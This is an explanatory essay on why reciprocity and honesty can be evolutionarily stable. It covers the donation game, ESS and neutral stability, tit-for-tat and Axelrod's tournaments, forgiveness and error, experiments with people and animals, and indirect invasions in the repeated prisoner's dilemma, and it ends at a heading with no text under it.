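# Why reciprocity and honesty can be evolutionarily stable, and what that implies for cooperative norms

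## The puzzle of costly cooperation and the meaning of stability

Reciprocity means helping those who help and withholding help from those who do not. Honesty, in the biological sense, means sending signals that reliably give the receiver true information. Both are familiar in human life, and biologists have described versions of both in other animals. Yet both look fragile, because an individual that takes help without returning it, or lies whenever lying benefits it, seems bound to do better than neighbours that do neither.

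Evolutionary game theory uses mathematics to study when traits like cooperation and honesty can last despite their disadvantages to the individual. It treats behaviours as strategies in a population, where strategies that bring their users more offspring or more imitators become more common. Since the 1970s, biologists and economists have used it to explain cooperation between unrelated individuals. Cooperation can last when the same two individuals meet again and can return favours (direct reciprocity), or when third parties reward a good reputation (indirect reciprocity). Honesty can last when lying harms the liar more than it helps. Philosophers are interested because norms of fairness and truthfulness look like the human form of these traits.

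### Why helping others is a puzzle

Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, which warns the group but draws attention to the caller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out that a monkey that keeps quiet still benefits from the calls of others and runs less risk itself. Quiet monkeys should therefore leave more offspring, and callers should eventually disappear.

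The puzzle concerns help that requires the helper to give something up. Plenty of helpful behaviour involves no such sacrifice. An animal that joins a herd, for example, lowers its own risk from predators and, as a by-product, that of the others. It would gain nothing by cheating, since staying away would only leave it more exposed.

Game theorists capture it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Four payoffs define it: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > P > S. The simplest version is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the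 Evolution of Cooperation*, writes its four payoffs as b, b − c, 0 and −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting saves the player 1 in either column. Yet two defectors go home with nothing, and two cooperators with 2 each.

Now suppose a very large population in which individuals meet at random, play once, and leave offspring of their own type in proportion to their payoffs. Let x be the share of cooperators. Everyone meets a cooperator with probability x, so the expected payoffs are:

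f(C) = bx − c  
f(D) = bx

The population average is m = x·f(C) + (1 − x)·f(D) = (b − c)x. The standard model of change is the replicator equation, under which a strategy grows at a rate proportional to its share and to the gap between its payoff and the average:

dx/dt = x(f(C) − m)

The gap is bx − c − (b − c)x, which simplifies to −c(1 − x). So:

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x)

This is negative for every mixture of the two types, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero. The benefit b does not appear in the result because defectors meet cooperators as often as cooperators do, so a larger b raises both payoffs equally. With c = 1, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 1% in about 9.2 units of time. The average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02 over the same period, even though the type with the higher payoff always spreads.

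Cultural imitation can destroy cooperation in the same way that natural selection on genes can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports a result by Schlag, who imagined people each comparing their last payoff with that of someone picked at random. If the other person did better, they copy that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The replicator equation also describes how strategies spread among these people.

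Random meeting, however, is essential. The same entry describes simulations by Nowak and May in which individuals play only with their neighbours on a square grid. With T = 2.8, R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, defectors take over the grid within six generations in the run shown. With T lowered to 1.2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperators and defectors coexist, and the population alternates between two patterns. Cooperators in clusters mostly help one another. The general term for this is assortment, the degree to which individuals meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance.

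Kin selection is the best-established source of assortment. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread when rb > c, where r is the probability that helper and recipient share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. With b = 3 and c = 1, help can spread between siblings (1.5 > 1) but not between cousins (0.375 < 1). Group selection is the idea that groups rich in helpers outlast groups of shirkers. Its best-known weakness is what Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within": a selfish mutant out-reproduces the helpers in its group, usually well before competition between groups can correct the damage. Biologists still dispute how the two theories relate, though newer versions of group selection are mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most if not all cases. Reciprocity is a separate route to cooperation, open to individuals who share no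 recent ancestor.

### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and neutral stability

To claim that reciprocity or honesty is stable is to claim that it would resist replacement, and game theorists have several grades of resistance.

The weakest notion of stability is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the donation game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could switch to defection and earn 3 instead of 2.

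A population at a Nash equilibrium can still be displaced, because a deviant may do as well as everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game with two strategies, in which each player earns 2 if both choose the first and 1 otherwise. A population that always plays the second is at a Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviant still earns 1. But once deviants make up a share e of the population, they sometimes meet each other and average 1 + e, while everyone else still earns 1, so the second strategy disappears.

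John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter standard in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS. Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the underlying idea, which he had seen in an unpublished manuscript. "Dr Price is better at having ideas than at publishing them", he wrote, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* preserves. The definition is easiest to follow as Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, laid it out. Write E(J, I) for the expected payoff to strategy J when it plays against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

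1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The definition has two conditions because a rare mutant seldom meets its own kind. If nearly everyone plays I, nearly every encounter is with an I-player, so whichever strategy does better against I has the advantage. If I and J do equally well against I, the few encounters with J make the difference, and I must do better against J than J does against itself.

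Defection in the donation game meets the first condition, since a defector among defectors earns 0 and a cooperator among defectors earns −1. The Hawk-Dove game illustrates the second condition. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight until one suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by 4, doves retreat from hawks, and two doves share the resource. A hawk therefore averages −1 against a hawk and gets 2 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against another dove. Pure hawks and pure doves both average 0.5 against an animal that plays hawk half the time and dove the other half. This mixed strategy also averages 0.5 against itself, so it does not meet the first condition. But it averages −0.5 against hawks, who get −1 against each other, and 1.5 against doves, who get 1 against each other, so it meets the second condition and is an ESS.

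An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once nearly everyone uses it, does strictly better than any rare alternative. Hofbauer and colleagues made "rare" precise in 1979 by proving that a strategy is an ESS exactly when there is some threshold share of the population below which any single type of mutant earns strictly less than the incumbents.

A neutrally stable strategy must do at least as well as any rare mutant, whereas an ESS must do strictly better. García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that every ESS is neutrally stable, and that every neutrally stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium when everyone plays it. Suppose there are three strategies, A, B and Z. A and B earn 1 whenever they meet themselves or each other, while a Z mutant earns only 1/2 against either. In a population of A-players, Z dies out, but B does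 exactly as well as A, so its share can drift up or down by chance. A is therefore neutrally stable but not an ESS. Much of the theory of reciprocity depends on this distinction, because no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an ESS, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can at best be neutrally stable.

All of these stability results depend on which alternative strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that researchers usually choose a few strategies by hand, while any real biological system has countless ways to deviate. A strategy that is stable against two rivals may be invaded by a third that the model left out.

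### Persisting, spreading and caring

An ESS is a state that a population stays in once it gets there. Stability does not explain how the population reached that state, and García and Traulsen think the initial evolution of cooperation is usually harder to explain than its persistence.

Suppose two hunting methods each work only if both partners use the same one. The good method gives each partner a payoff of 2, the poor method gives each 1, and mismatched partners get nothing. Both methods are ESSs. If a share x of the population uses the good method, its users average 2x and the others average 1 − x, so the good method spreads only if x is above one third. When only a few hunters use it, they seldom meet a matching partner, so they do worse than the others and the method disappears. Maynard Smith had already noted that a game may have more than one ESS and that the starting mix then determines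 which one the population reaches.

A strategy can also spread when rare but fail to last. In rock-paper-scissors, paper invades a population of rock-players, and scissors then invades the paper-players. The game has no ESS. We therefore need separate arguments to show that cooperation can get started and that it will last once established.

A second confusion is between altruistic behavior and altruistic motives. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's expected number of offspring and raises someone else's, whatever the actor intended. By that definition, a sterile worker ant is highly altruistic. In humans, an act can be altruistic in either sense without being altruistic in the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that a kind act may leave everyone's reproduction unchanged, while a purely self-interested act may greatly increase somebody else's. He also argued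 that parents who care about their children will probably raise more of them than parents who only pretend to. If so, selection among "selfish" genes can produce people who are not selfish. García and Traulsen similarly distinguish a proximate explanation of human cooperation, such as a liking for fair outcomes, from the ultimate explanation of why people came to have that liking.

Help that brings a larger benefit in return is no sacrifice over a whole lifetime, so in that respect reciprocity is only delayed self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism accepts that "reciprocal altruism" is strictly a misnomer. "Costly" therefore has to mean costly at the time of the act. But this concerns the behaviour's effects on reproduction and leaves open what the helper wants. Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson made a related point about kin selection, arguing that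 calling help that evolves in this way "really selfish" reserves the word "altruistic" for behaviour that could never evolve.

### Five disturbances

The ESS test is narrow because it assumes an infinite population, one type of mutant at a time, and fixed payoffs. In its basic form, it also assumes that players carry out their strategies without error. Robustness is the broader matter of how far cooperation survives a disturbance, and it can differ from one disturbance to the next. Five kinds of disturbance matter for reciprocity and honesty.

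1. Rare exploiters. A few individuals appear who take help without giving any, or who send false signals. This is the disturbance for which Maynard Smith built his two conditions, and in the one-shot donation game even a tiny share of defectors is enough to ruin cooperation.

2. Drift. In a finite population, the shares of equally successful strategies wander by chance. The wandering does no harm in itself, but it can strip a population of its defences, as when unconditional helpers gradually replace individuals who would have retaliated against a cheat.

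3. Mistakes. Someone tries to help and fails, or misreads what another did. Two players who each answer defection with defection may then go on punishing each other over an accident.

4. Changed payoffs. Helping becomes dearer, or less useful. If the cost in the kin-selection example rises from 1 to 2, help for a full sibling no longer satisfies Hamilton's rule, because 1.5 is less than 2.

5. Changed power. One party becomes able to take the benefit by force, to manage without the other's help, or to shrug off retaliation. The donation game gives both players the same choices and the same amount to lose. Without that symmetry, the weaker player may have nothing left to withhold.

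## How repeated meetings make returning favours pay

In the one-shot donation game, a defector takes the help and never meets the donor again. The biologist Robert Trivers asked what changes if the two may meet again with their roles reversed. His example in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) is a drowning man who has a 1 in 2 chance of dying unless a passer-by jumps in. The passer-by runs a 1 in 20 risk of drowning, in which case both die. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing by taking that risk. But if he may later need rescuing by the man he saved, each man swaps a 1 in 2 risk of death for a combined risk of about 1 in 10, made up of 1 in 20 as the rescuer and 1 in 20 as the man in the water.

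A man could do better still by accepting rescue and never offering it, so the arrangement depends on other people noticing. Trivers argued that selection favours reciprocal help when individuals have many chances to help over a lifetime, when they keep meeting the same few others, and when partners need help about equally often and give up about as much to provide it. Long lives, little movement between groups and dependence on one another make these conditions more likely. Cheats must also lose by cheating, so helpers must tell individuals apart and stop helping those who gave nothing back. They need not keep a conscious tally, and Trivers thought that in humans emotions such as gratitude and guilt do much to keep people returning favours.

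Trivers's animal cases were weaker than his argument. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, so the cleaner gets its meal at once and makes no sacrifice. Trivers argued that the larger fish does not swallow the cleaner at the end because it will need the same cleaner again. He also discussed alarm calls in birds, but nobody had shown that birds stop calling for neighbours that keep quiet. Calling may also protect the caller directly, because a predator that makes a kill learns to hunt in that place.

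### When tit-for-tat resists defectors

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton turned the idea into a model in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981). Two individuals play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and after each round they meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. A player can now base its move on what the other did before. The simplest strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

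Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). Each round pays b − c, which gives each player an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Someone who always defects gets b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists always defect when:

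(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, and so:

w > c/b

The rule can also be written wb > c, which is Hamilton's rb > c with w, the chance of another meeting, in place of r, relatedness. With b = 3 and c = 1, w must exceed one third. At w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average, so a tit-for-tat player earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player, while a defector earns only 3. At w = 0.25, the average falls to 1.33 rounds. Mutual cooperation then earns 2.67 and defection still earns 3, so tit-for-tat is no longer stable.

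A subtler cheat might alternate between defecting and cooperating, which keeps drawing tit-for-tat back into helping. It earns 3, then −1, then 3 again, and its expected total is (b − wc)/(1 − w²), or about 11 at w = 0.9. That is more than constant defection earns but well below the 20 that tit-for-tat earns against itself. Axelrod and Hamilton proved that if neither of these two cheats can do better than tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player, no other strategy can. In the donation game, both comparisons give the same condition, w > c/b. With other payoffs the two thresholds can differ. When T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, tit-for-tat needs w above 1/2 to resist constant defection and above 2/3 to resist alternation.

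An unconditional cooperator, however, does exactly as well among tit-for-tat players, which is why tit-for-tat is at best neutrally stable.

### How reciprocators get started

These are the expected totals at w = 0.9 for the player choosing the row:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 |

The second column gives the payoffs against defectors. The first reciprocator in a population of defectors loses 1 to each new partner before it stops helping, while the defectors get 0 from one another. A population of defectors is therefore stable too, as the poor hunting method was.

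Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that reciprocators can spread among defectors by clustering, which means meeting each other more often than they would by chance. Let p be the share of the reciprocators' meetings that are with each other. Their average payoff is 20p − (1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 0 when p > 1/21, or just under 5%. The general condition is p > c(1 − w)/(b − wc), so at w = 0.5 the reciprocators need more than 20% of their meetings to be with each other. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that kinship could supply the first clusters, since relatives often live together and already have a reason to help each other. Defectors cannot invade a population of reciprocators by clustering, because they earn less the more often they meet each other.

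The 5% figure assumes a cluster so small that the defectors hardly ever meet it. If everyone meets at random, defectors also exploit the newcomers, and tit-for-tat must make up a share x of the whole population large enough that 20x − (1 − x) > 3x, which means x > 1/18, or about 5.6%. At w = 0.9, assortment therefore lowers the threshold only slightly, but it lets a handful of individuals who meet each other often succeed without making up 5.6% of the population.

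In a small population, chance can also help reciprocity spread. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak consider a population of ten with the same costs, benefits and continuation probability. One tit-for-tat player among nine defectors averages a payoff of −0.10 a round, against 0.03 for the defectors. If a second tit-for-tat player appears by chance, the averages become 0.13 and 0.07, and selection favours reciprocity. A single tit-for-tat mutant's chance of taking over can therefore exceed 1 in 10, the chance it would have if payoffs made no difference.

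### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a tournament that Axelrod ran before he worked with Hamilton. It had 14 entries, all computer programs, most of them submitted by experts in game theory. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest program and won with the highest average score.

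If players know that a game will last 200 rounds, both should defect in the last round because there is no future help to lose. Nothing in round 199 can then affect round 200, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For the second tournament, Axelrod instead announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which makes w about 0.997. In practice he drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair without telling the entrants. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports that there were 62 entrants, all of whom had been able to study the first results, and that tit-for-tat won again.

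Tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It won because it scored well with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, it does not try to beat its partner, and it is easy to understand.

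A strategy's average score depends on which other strategies it plays against, so tit-for-tat's success may have been partly due to the other entries. Hilbe and colleagues point out that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament if anybody had entered it.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They recovered the original Fortran code for 63 strategies, altered it only enough to run on modern machines, and played the second tournament 25,000 times. The winner varied because some of the programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so with different luck Borufsen's program might have become the famous one. It mostly behaves like tit-for-tat, but it also has ways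 of breaking out of mutual retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether its partner looks random or hostile.

In the reruns, the program that originally came second fell to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found an uninitialised variable in its code but could not establish whether the bug had affected the 1980 result. They also found that the original field was unusually favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to dislodge as long as Axelrod's entrants made up most of the competition. The original top fifteen strategies all cooperated in at least 80% of their moves in the reruns, so a strategy that avoids defecting first would do well among them.

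According to *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about the same study, tit-for-tat did not win when the organisers greatly enlarged the field by adding every strategy they had available. The best of Axelrod's second-tournament entries came sixteenth, and researchers had trained almost all of the fifteen above it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The tournaments are good evidence that conditional cooperation can do well against a mix of strategies, but not that tit-for-tat is the best way of doing it.

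### One mistake between two reciprocators

The calculations so far assume that nobody slips. Now let two tit-for-tat players cooperate until the first of them defects by accident. The second copies the defection in the next round, just as the first is copying the second's earlier cooperation. In the round after that they swap places again:

| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
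| 1 | C, C | 2, 2 |
| 2 (slip) | D, C | 3, −1 |
| 3 | C, D | −1, 3 |
| 4 | D, C | 3, −1 |
| 5 | C, D | −1, 3 |

Each player now averages 1 per round instead of 2. The pattern continues until another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation. Over a very long game with rare mistakes, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternating retaliation. The average payoff is 1, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes don't raise this long-run average, because they also leave the players stuck in retaliation or defection for longer.

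**Generous tit-for-tat** deals with this by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. If q = 0.5, a slip leads on average to one act of retaliation before both players cooperate again.

Too much generosity invites exploitation, and we can calculate the limit. In a very long game a constant defector gets bq a round from a generous partner, while two generous players get b − c each. Defection does not pay as long as bq < b − c, or:

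q < 1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive up to two thirds of defections if the game is very long. In shorter games, the probability of forgiving a defection, q, must stay below a lower limit, 1 − c/(wb), because the game may end before the defector is punished. When the probability of another meeting, w, is 0.9, this limit is about 0.63. If q = 0.5, a player who always defects earns 16.5, less than the 20 it would have earned by cooperating. If q = 0.7, it earns 21.9, so it does better by defecting. With no forgiveness (q = 0), the condition for cooperation to be stable reduces to w > c/b.

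Hilbe and colleagues describe simulations in which populations often moved from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat. Strict retaliation seems to help cooperation start among defectors but to be less useful once most partners cooperate.

**Win-stay lose-shift** restores cooperation after a mistake without forgiving defections. It cooperates first, then repeats its last move if that earned at least the reward for mutual cooperation, and otherwise switches. If two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, that player earns 3 and defects again, while its partner earns −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both return to cooperation in the next round. Hilbe and colleagues show that this is the only strategy based on just the previous round that sustains mutual cooperation, answers a defection with at least one defection, and recovers from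 a mistake after at most one further round.

However, win-stay lose-shift does worse than tit-for-tat against a constant defector. When both defect, its payoff of 0 makes it switch back to cooperating, so it cooperates every other round and gives the defector another 3 each time. At w = 0.9 the defector makes about 15.8, still less than 20, but win-stay lose-shift loses about 5.3, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat. It resists defectors only if w > c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the example, so it needs longer relationships or larger benefits than tit-for-tat does.

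Both repairs assume that the players move at the same time. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) points out that much real helping happens in turns, as when bats share blood or primates groom each other. Turn-taking makes mistakes more damaging. If one tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, its partner defects in reply, the first player copies that, and neither cooperates again unless there is a second mistake. Win-stay lose-shift also loses its quick recovery, because the pair's successive moves repeat the cycle defect, defect, cooperate. Generous tit-for-tat still recovers, because players respond to each defection with cooperation with probability q. Applying Sun and colleagues' conditions for stable cooperation in a very long turn-taking game gives the same limit on q as before, 1 − c/b.

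### People in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the rule w > c/b with a die. They roll it after each round, and the game continues if the roll falls in a given range, which lets them choose w. The economist Pedro Dal Bó did this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). When there was no chance of another round, his subjects cooperated in fewer than one choice in ten. With w = 3/4, they cooperated in more than one in three. He also ran games with a fixed, announced number of rounds equal to the expected length of the random games. Subjects cooperated less in these, so the continuing chance of another round mattered, not just the number of rounds.

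Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette then asked what happens once people have had practice. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), 266 students at New York University played many repeated games in a row, each against a new partner. The experimenters set w at 1/2 or 3/4 and the reward for mutual cooperation at 32, 40 or 48 points. The other payoffs stayed at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The invasion calculation gives the share of tit-for-tat players that there would have to be among one's partners before tit-for-tat earned more than always defect:

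| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1/2 | No share is enough | 72% | 38% |
| w = 3/4 | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Where no share is enough, cooperation dwindled as the students gained experience. It became common in the most favourable case, with w = 3/4 and R = 48. In the intermediate case of w = 3/4 and R = 32, experienced players mostly stopped cooperating, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that neither an equilibrium that supports cooperation nor a share below 50% in the table guarantees it. A person who starts by cooperating risks meeting a partner who defects, and the theory's threshold does not account for how likely that is.

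People also seem to use generous strategies. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran games in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperating after a punishment. Across the experiments that Hilbe and colleagues review, people generally cooperate more when they expect more rounds, when the benefit is large relative to the cost and when errors are rare. These subjects had read the rules and could reason about them, so the experiments show that the incentive works on people, but not that it has led natural selection to favour cooperation in other species.

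### How common is reciprocity in animals?

Some biologists doubt that reciprocity is common among animals. Peter Hammerstein's *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?* (2003) argues that models based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma leave out too much. They give animals no way to leave a bad partner, although many real animals can, and they assume that animals can learn and remember what reciprocity requires. Tim Clutton-Brock, in *Cooperation between Non-kin in Animal Societies* (2009), also found little firm evidence of reciprocity. He thought that in many supposed exchanges, both animals probably gain at once or one manipulates the other.

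To meet this objection, an observer has to show that the helper gave something up, that the return came later and that the animal would have withheld help from a partner that gave none. The last is the hardest to see in the wild, but an experiment on flycatchers comes close. When an owl threatens a nest, neighbouring pairs may join in attacking it. Indrikis Krams and colleagues presented 32 pairs with owls near two neighbouring nests, one belonging to a pair that had helped them before and the other to a pair that had not. As Stevens and Duque (2016) report, 30 pairs attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at home, and none went to the pair that had not helped. If flycatchers attacked owls only to make their own nests safer, one would expect their choice to depend on the owl and not on who had helped them before. Still, the experiment tested only a single favour and its return,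 not a long relationship.

Vampire bats form long-term relationships. A bat that goes without blood for about three days dies, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry one. Critics suggested that the donors were helping relatives, mistaking others for relatives, or giving way to harassment. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson tested these explanations in captivity for *Food Sharing in Vampire Bats* (2013). On 48 days over two years, they fasted one of 20 bats and recorded who fed it. The bats were equally familiar with each other but differed in relatedness. The amount a bat had received from another was the best predictor of how much it gave that bat, and was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if kinship made no difference. Donors also started the sharing more often than recipients did, which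 counts against harassment.

The bats are probably not playing tit-for-tat in any strict sense. The result is a correlation across pairs, and two bats that like each other for some other reason would also feed each other. It also did not show a bat refusing food to a particular partner because that partner had refused it. Carter and colleagues (2020) later put unfamiliar bats together and found that they groomed one another first and began to share food only afterwards. This looks like a way of testing a partner with a smaller favour before risking a meal. It fits Trivers's conditions better than it fits a rule that copies the last move, and a bat with a long-standing partner has good reason to overlook one night when that partner doesn't share.

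A preference for immediate rewards may explain some of the failures. David Stephens and colleagues had captive blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). In some treatments, the food accumulated over several rounds before the birds could eat it, which removed the temptation of an immediate reward. The jays kept cooperating only when their food accumulated and their opponent reciprocated. An animal that gives little weight to later meals behaves as though w were low, even if it is certain to meet the same partner again.

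## Why no strategy in the repeated game is permanently stable

Tit-for-tat players can keep defectors out when w exceeds c/b, but a population of defectors can also keep out the occasional tit-for-tat player. Many other populations, with levels of cooperation between these two, are stable in the same sense. None of them lasts forever, because harmless variants can build up and let in a strategy that could not have invaded without them.

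### The folk theorem

The general result is the folk theorem. When w is high enough, two players in a Nash equilibrium can get any pair of average payoffs that the game's four outcomes make possible, as long as each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection. In the donation game that payoff is 0, so two players who do equally well could average anything from 0 to 2 a round.

Threats sustain these equilibria. Suppose two players cooperate in odd-numbered rounds, defect in even-numbered ones, and both defect forever if either departs from the pattern. At w = 0.9, each expects a total of about 10.5, roughly half of what full cooperation would bring. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 and then nothing. One who cooperates in an even round loses 1 and triggers permanent defection. Neither can gain by changing alone, although both would prefer to cooperate throughout.

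An equilibrium can also favor one player. If one player cooperates in every round and the other cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds, under the same threat, the first expects a payoff of about 5.8 and the second about 24.7. The first player still does better by accepting this than by defecting, which would earn at most 3.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible without making it likely. To predict what evolution will produce, we need a way to choose among the equilibria, and the ESS test is the obvious candidate.

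### No strategy passes the ESS test

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that the same is true of every pure strategy, meaning any strategy that never chooses its moves at random. They thought this cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions about how reciprocity evolves.

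When two players with the same pure strategy meet and neither makes a mistake, the game can follow only one course, and most of the responses the strategy specifies are never used. A mutant can behave identically along that course and differ only in one of the unused responses. It then earns exactly what the residents earn, both against them and against its own kind, but the definition of an ESS requires the residents to do strictly better.

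Among tit-for-tat players, such a mutant might always cooperate. Among defectors, it might play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Both mutants are harmless as long as they meet only residents.

### Indirect invasion in both directions

An indirect invasion is a takeover in two steps: a harmless variant spreads by chance, and then a strategy that exploits it enters. These are the expected totals at b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9 for the player choosing the row:

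| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Always defect | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Start with a population of tit-for-tat players and let the share of unconditional cooperators, y, drift upwards. Everyone still earns 20, so selection does nothing to stop it. A rare defector would average 3(1 − y) + 30y, and it can enter when:

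3(1 − y) + 30y > 20

This simplifies to y > 17/27, or about 63%. The general threshold is 1 − c/(wb), which is also the limit on how often a generous tit-for-tat player can forgive without making defection profitable. The limits match because a defector does equally well when every partner forgives 63% of defections and when 63% of partners forgive all of them.

Defectors can invade a population more easily than they can take it over. Let t be the share of tit-for-tat players and d the share of defectors. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat earns d(18t − 1) more than the population average, so its share rises whenever defectors are present and t is above 1/18. If unconditional cooperators make up between 63% and about 94% of the population when the defectors arrive, the defectors spread at first by exploiting them. But tit-for-tat also becomes more common, and the defectors die out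 as they run out of partners to exploit. Defectors take over completely only if drift has left tit-for-tat with less than 1/18 of the population.

A population of defectors can be invaded in a similar way. In García and van Veelen's example, suspicious tit-for-tat first drifts into the population. It defects first and meets only defection, so it behaves just like the others. A second mutant cooperates in its first two rounds and then copies its partner. At w = 0.9, this mutant loses 1.9 against a defector but earns 17 against suspicious tit-for-tat, which answers its first cooperative move by cooperating from then on. The second mutant can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 10% of the population.

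The first step need not depend on chance. Suppose suspicious tit-for-tat players keep appearing in small numbers in a population of tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats players. Tit-for-tat alternates retaliation with them and earns about 8.9, while tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against their opening defection and earns 17. Selection therefore favours tit-for-two-tats. Once it exceeds about 90% of the population, suspicious tit-for-tat can spread too, because it earns 21 against tit-for-two-tats.

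García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium can be invaded in this way when w is large enough, because some neutral mutant can always drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. This is a stronger result than the absence of an ESS, since a strategy could fail the ESS test only because of neutral mutants that never help another mutant invade.

Whether populations take these routes in practice depends on which mutants appear, so García and van Veelen ran simulations. They represented each strategy as a finite automaton, a simple machine that chooses its next move based on its current internal state and its opponent's last move. Mutations could change a machine's responses or add and remove states, with no limit on its size. The game was the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 added to every payoff, and w was 0.75. In populations of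 512 and 1,024, with one individual in 10,000 mutating each generation, cooperation repeatedly emerged and broke down, and average payoffs rose and fell with it.

García and van Veelen counted a population as having settled on a strategy when at least 90% of it used that strategy, which let them ignore the mutants that kept appearing and failing to spread. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria. In populations above 500, more than 80% of the departures from these equilibria were indirect invasions, and at a population of 1,000 all of them were. They concluded that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, because the theorem covers every deterministic strategy, however much memory or computation it uses. How new strategies arise matters more, because it affects how long a population cooperates before the right mutants appear.

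### What can slow or stop the cycle

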